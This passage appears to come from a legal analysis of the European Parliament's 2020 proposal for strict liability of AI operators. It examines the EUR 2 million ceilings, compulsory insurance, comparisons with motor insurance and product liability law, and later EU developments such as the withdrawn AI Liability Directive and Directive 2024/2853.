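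National strict liability raises a similar problem. Under Article 4(5), the regulation takes priority over national law where the two conflict on whether a system falls under strict liability. Germany already imposes strict liability for self-driving cars, so its law may not conflict with the regulation on this point, but Article 2(3) does not preserve national traffic law either. Lagodinsky wanted the regulation to take priority only where its rules were more favourable to victims, but the Parliament did not include that condition.

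Whether the ceiling applied per event or per person could greatly affect compensation, as the earlier example of three pedestrians hit by a self-driving car shows. Under German law, they would receive 80 percent of their losses. If the 2020 text had replaced that law, they would have received only 16 percent under a per-event ceiling, or EUR 960,000, EUR 640,000 and EUR 400,000. Under a per-person ceiling, each would have received EUR 2 million.

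### The two texts compared

| Point | 2019 report | 2020 text |
|---|---|---|
| Source of any cap | Existing rules for comparable risks | Article 5, with the same amounts for every listed system |
| Scope of strict liability | Technologies that may typically cause significant harm in non-private environments | AI systems on an exhaustive list, whether they operate physically or virtually |
| Who is strictly liable | The operator with more control over the risk | All operators jointly, except backend operators covered by the Product Liability Directive |
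| Insurance | Compulsory only where an analysis of the risk supports it | Compulsory for every listed system |
| Funds | A fund for unidentified or uninsured technology where insurance is compulsory | No publicly funded EU scheme; temporary national funds in exceptional cases |
| Parallel fault claims against the operator | Kept | Not named in Article 2(3) |

The rule on who is liable matters most for self-driving cars. Nart asked for the experts' rule, but the Parliament made each operator liable for the whole sum and let whoever paid recover a share from the others according to each one's degree of control. This usually helps victims, who can choose the operator most able to pay. But if the backend operator is also the car's manufacturer, the Product Liability Directive applies to it instead. A victim who could not prove a defect would then have a strict liability claim only against the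 owner, who may be a private individual.

The provisions on funds only partly address losses above the ceilings. Recital 22 encourages member states to set up a temporary special fund if compensation far exceeds the maximum, for example after an accident with many victims, but it does not say who should finance the fund. Voss had rejected publicly funded schemes as an unnecessary burden on taxpayers, but he accepted temporary national funds after a mass disaster. A recital creates no duty, so victims would have depended on a government's decision after the accident. The lone victim who lost EUR 3 million would probably not have qualified, because recital 22 is aimed at exceptional cases.

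The 2019 report had not ruled out caps, but the Parliament departed from it by setting the same fixed ceilings for all listed risks. The experts' argument from comparable risks allows a different cap for each kind of danger, or no cap. Under Article 5, a pavement-sweeping machine would have had the same ceilings as a system controlling a city's traffic lights, although a failure of the traffic system could cause dozens of collisions.

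The amounts would also have been hard to change. Article 5 has no mechanism for the regular adjustment that the experts had suggested. The Commission would have reviewed the regulation every three years and could have proposed amendments. It could have used its delegated power only to change the list, so it could have added a new kind of machine within months but not set a separate ceiling for it.

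## The case for the ceilings, the objections, and later EU law

The Parliament gave only one direct reason for the size of its ceilings, which was that each concerned one person's harm. Its comments on insurance and innovation imply two further arguments, that insurers had little data on AI accidents and that heavy liability could keep small firms out of the market.

### One victim and one operation

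In recital 16 of the 2020 text, the European Parliament called for a "significantly lower ceiling" than the one in the Product Liability Directive. It reasoned that the proposed regulation dealt with harm to one person from one operation of an AI system, whereas a product defect can affect a whole product line.

Article 16 of the 1985 directive allowed each member state to limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, as long as the limit was at least 70 million ECU. Germany chose EUR 85 million, while most countries set no limit. Galbois-Lehalle (2021), in *AI and Civil Liability*, a commentary for a research chair in Grenoble, objects that product liability has no ceiling at all, which is true of France but not of Germany.

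Part of the Parliament's argument is sound. A faulty brake in 10,000 cars can cause dozens of accidents, and a limit for all of them together should be higher than a limit for one. But a limit of EUR 85 million for a whole series rarely reduces what one victim can recover. If a defective brake costs a pedestrian EUR 3 million, she can recover all of it from the producer unless very many other people were also hurt. Under Article 5 of the 2020 text, she could recover only EUR 2 million, even if she were the only victim.

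The argument also works only if each victim has a separate ceiling. The wording of the pro rata rule suggests one ceiling for the whole event. In that case, many victims may have to share EUR 2 million, and the argument no longer justifies the low figure. Voss's May 2020 draft for the European Parliament was more consistent, because it justified the lower ceiling by referring to a single operation rather than a single person, and allowed EUR 10 million for everyone harmed.

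A single operation of an AI system can harm many people. Antunes (2021), in *A responsabilidade civil aplicável à inteligência artificial*, points out that the Parliament treated the number of people affected as a sign of high risk in recital 13, but set the amounts as if only individuals could be harmed. His examples of wider harm include cyberattacks on systems that control road or air traffic, or that supply water and electricity. He suggests raising the limit with the number of people a system could foreseeably injure, much as Portuguese law sets different maximums for individual and collective transport. This is closer to the 2019 experts' argument from comparable risks than a single figure is, but it would require an estimate of the number of victims for each kind of system.

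The 2020 text does not define "operation", and software makes it harder to say what counts as one. Suppose a faulty update makes 50 self-driving cars crash on the same morning. If each journey is a separate operation, there are 50 ceilings and up to EUR 100 million for injuries, even if each ceiling covers all the victims of a crash. If the update is the operation, the victims of all 50 crashes might have to share EUR 2 million. This second reading would apply the low ceiling to a case very like a defective product line, for which the Parliament accepted a much higher limit.

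### Insurance without claims data

The Parliament noted in paragraphs 24 and 25 of its resolution that insurers had little data on the risks of AI, and that uncertainty should not make premiums prohibitively high. Recitals 21 and 22 add that insurers rely on past claims and that the market would need time to adapt. The ceilings are closely connected to premiums because operators would have had to buy cover up to those amounts, though none of these passages presents the ceilings as a way to lower premiums. Antunes explicitly links the ceilings to insurance. He accepts maximum amounts as a natural condition of compulsory insurance, and thinks the Parliament needed limits attractive enough for an insurance market to develop.

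A calculation shows why a ceiling helps when data are scarce. Suppose an insurer covers a fleet of robots and expects to pay EUR 2 million a year for small accidents. It also expects occasional accidents costing EUR 10 million each, but cannot tell whether they will happen every ten years or every two. The table gives the insurer's average yearly payments in each case.

| | Large accident every 10 years | Large accident every 2 years |
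|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | EUR 3.0 million | EUR 7.0 million |
| Ceiling of EUR 2 million per accident | EUR 2.2 million | EUR 3.0 million |

Without a ceiling, the insurer's two estimates are EUR 4 million apart. With one, they are EUR 0.8 million apart, so the insurer can charge less for the uncertainty. However, the accident still costs EUR 10 million, and the victims now bear EUR 8 million of it.

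The Parliament also proposed measures that would cost victims nothing. Insurers could use more of the data that AI systems generate, and the Commission could help them develop new kinds of insurance policy. These measures would take time, which is an argument for a temporary ceiling, but the ceiling in Article 5 has no end date.

Voss was more confident that insurers would offer a suitable product if operators needed one, and his draft predicted this even with a ceiling of EUR 10 million for injuries. He may have been too optimistic, but the Parliament cited no estimate of premiums for either his ceiling or the one it adopted.

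### Motor insurance as the model

The Parliament referred to the EU's Motor Insurance Directive (*Directive 2009/103/EC*, 2009) when it explained the duty to insure. In its summary of the resolution, it called for cover "similar to that for motor vehicles", though the amounts were not very similar. The directive originally required motor insurance of at least EUR 5 million per accident or EUR 1 million per victim for injuries. By October 2020, adjustments for inflation had raised these amounts to EUR 6.07 million and EUR 1.22 million. *Directive (EU) 2021/2118* (2021) raised them again.

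| | Injuries, per accident (EUR) | Injuries, per victim (EUR) |
|---|---|---|
| Motor insurance minimum, 2009 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Motor insurance minimum, October 2020 | 6,070,000 | 1,220,000 |
| Motor insurance minimum, 2021 directive | 6,450,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Ceiling in the 2020 text, if per event | 2,000,000 | No separate amount |
| Ceiling in the 2020 text, if per person | No overall amount | 2,000,000 |

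Member states can choose between the two motor insurance minimums. The Parliament's ceiling was about a third of the per-accident minimum at the time if it applied per event, and well above the per-victim minimum if it applied per person.

The amounts in the two laws also serve different purposes. The motor figures are the least that insurance must cover. According to *Civil liability insurance for motor vehicles*, a summary on the EU's law portal, EUR-Lex, the directive leaves liability and compensation to the member states. In a country without a cap, a driver who causes EUR 8 million of harm owes all of it, even if the insurer pays only EUR 6.45 million. The Parliament's EUR 2 million would have limited both the compulsory insurance and the amount owed.

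The Court of Justice of the EU had already held in *Mendes Ferreira* (2000) that a member state may not cap compensation for traffic victims below the minimum insurance cover, even if the driver was not at fault. A ceiling of EUR 2 million per event for self-driving cars could therefore have been lower than any cap a member state was allowed to set.

A defender of the ceilings could reply that motor insurers have decades of claims data and millions of customers, while the operators of a new kind of robot have neither. This is a good reason to start with lower ceilings for unfamiliar machines, but not for self-driving cars, which already needed motor insurance and which Voss had put on his list of high-risk systems. A fast delivery robot may need motor insurance too, because since the 2021 amendment the directive's definition of a vehicle has included motor vehicles that weigh more than 25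 kg and can exceed 14 km/h.

The motor minimums also keep pace with prices. The per-accident minimum for injuries rose by 29 percent between the 2009 and 2021 directives, and the Commission must review the amounts every five years from 22 December 2021. A fixed ceiling of EUR 2 million would have lost value over the same period.

### Small firms and the promise of full compensation

The Parliament wrote in recital 20 that AI exposes businesses to financial risk and that liability affects whether small firms and start-ups can raise capital and pay for research. In recital 5, it asked for a "strictly proportionate approach" so that such firms could develop and innovate.

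In the same recital, the Parliament promises victims a right to "full compensation" for the harm they have suffered. It added this promise, which was not in the recitals of the May draft, to the same text in which it lowered the ceilings. The promise and the ceilings do not conflict for most accidents, because the losses are below EUR 2 million. But a victim with a larger loss cannot receive full compensation from an operator who owes no more than the ceiling.

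Galbois-Lehalle considers the ceilings contrary to the "universal principle of full compensation", and concludes that the Parliament clearly favoured investment over protecting citizens. The principle is less universal than she suggests, since Germany and Austria both cap strict liability for traffic accidents. Her criticism is stronger when the ceilings are judged by the Parliament's own commitments. Besides recital 5, these include a statement in the annex to the resolution that citizens should have the same protection whether or not AI caused the harm.

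The ceilings were also a poorly targeted way to help small firms, because they applied equally to multinationals. Suppose a robot causes EUR 5 million of harm to one person, and its operator has EUR 2 million of insurance. Without a ceiling, the victim could collect at most EUR 2.2 million if the operator is a start-up with assets of EUR 200,000, but the full EUR 5 million if it is a large company. A ceiling of EUR 2 million therefore costs her EUR 200,000 in the first case and EUR 3 million in the second.

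The ceiling does protect the start-up, which this accident would otherwise bankrupt. The Parliament could have limited the ceiling to small firms, but then a victim's compensation would have depended on the size of the company that happened to injure her.

### Less reason to prevent large accidents

Liability also gives people a financial reason to avoid causing harm, as the Parliament acknowledged in recital 1. Economists object to caps because an operator who pays for only part of the harm will tend to spend too little on preventing it.

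Suppose a system has a 5 percent chance each year of causing an accident costing EUR 10 million. A backup system costing EUR 300,000 a year would reduce the chance to 1 percent. It would prevent an average of EUR 400,000 of harm a year, so it is worth buying. An operator liable for the whole loss would save that EUR 400,000 and so has a reason to buy the backup. With a liability ceiling of EUR 2 million, the operator would save only EUR 80,000 a year and would be better off without the backup.

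Insurance does not remove the problem, because any discount an insurer offers for the backup system will reflect only what the insurer would have had to pay.

Galbois-Lehalle adds that an operator may risk less liability with a high-risk system than with an ordinary one, for which national law might not cap liability. Over many accidents, the high-risk system could still cost its operator more, since more claims would succeed.

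The objection that ceilings weaken the incentive to prevent accidents applies only to some cases. A ceiling does not change that incentive for accidents that cost less than the ceiling, and a firm with few assets can lose only those assets, however large the claim. Safety law and the fear of losing customers also encourage care. The objection matters most for wealthy operators of systems that could injure many people at once, such as traffic control.

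### Temporary funds for losses above the ceiling

For very large losses, the Parliament relied on the temporary national funds in recital 22, which leaves the decision and the financing to governments. Compensation must exceed the ceiling "significantly", but the recital gives no threshold. If five people lose EUR 7.5 million and share EUR 2 million in compensation, one government might consider the EUR 5.5 million shortfall exceptional and another might not.

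The fund could also close before some injured people claim. Article 7 gives them 30 years to do so, while the fund would exist only "for a limited period of time". Someone whose injury worsens after ten years might still have a valid claim against the operator, but the fund might have closed and other victims might have used up the operator's share under the ceiling.

Motor insurance law gives victims more certainty. Every member state must have a body that compensates the victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles. Since the 2021 amendment, each must also have one that compensates victims when the insurer of the vehicle that caused the accident is insolvent. Victims therefore know in advance where to apply, although these bodies do not solve the problem of losses above the insured amount.

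Antunes criticizes the Parliament for leaving collective harm to exceptional, temporary funds. For high-risk systems, he proposes that social security or a separate fund pay victims, who would not have to establish liability. AI operators would finance the payments, and liability law would then determine how those responsible share the cost. This would remove most of the uncertainty about who pays, but he does not specify how much each victim should receive. A fund with fixed contributions could run short after a major accident and would then need a limit of its own.

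### What the EU did after 2020

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive instead of the regulation that the Parliament had requested. The directive would have kept fault liability but made fault claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. The proposal contained no strict liability for operators, no compulsory insurance and no ceilings. National law would have continued to determine the amount of compensation.

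The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2022), which accompanied the proposal, included a more far-reaching option that combined strict liability for certain AI uses with compulsory insurance. The Commission chose to start with rules on proof and reconsider strict liability later. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did so later that year, so the review of strict liability never took place.

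Product liability law changed more. In October 2024 the EU adopted Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It no longer allows member states to cap liability, and it abolishes the lower threshold for property damage. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. If a car sold in Germany in 2024 crashes in 2030 because of a defect, the old EUR 85 million limit can still apply.

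Recital 16 relied on the operator's ceiling being lower than the producer's, but after the change there is no producer ceiling for new products. If a legislature adopted the Parliament's amounts now, a pedestrian who lost EUR 3 million could claim all of it from the producer of a defective robot, but only EUR 2 million from its operator. If she could not prove a defect, she might receive only the operator's EUR 2 million.

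Strict liability for operators came up again in July 2025, when the Parliament published the study in which Bertolini recommended it for high-risk AI systems. The study found that neither the new Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with the risks of such systems, according to *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy. The study does not commit the Parliament to a new request.
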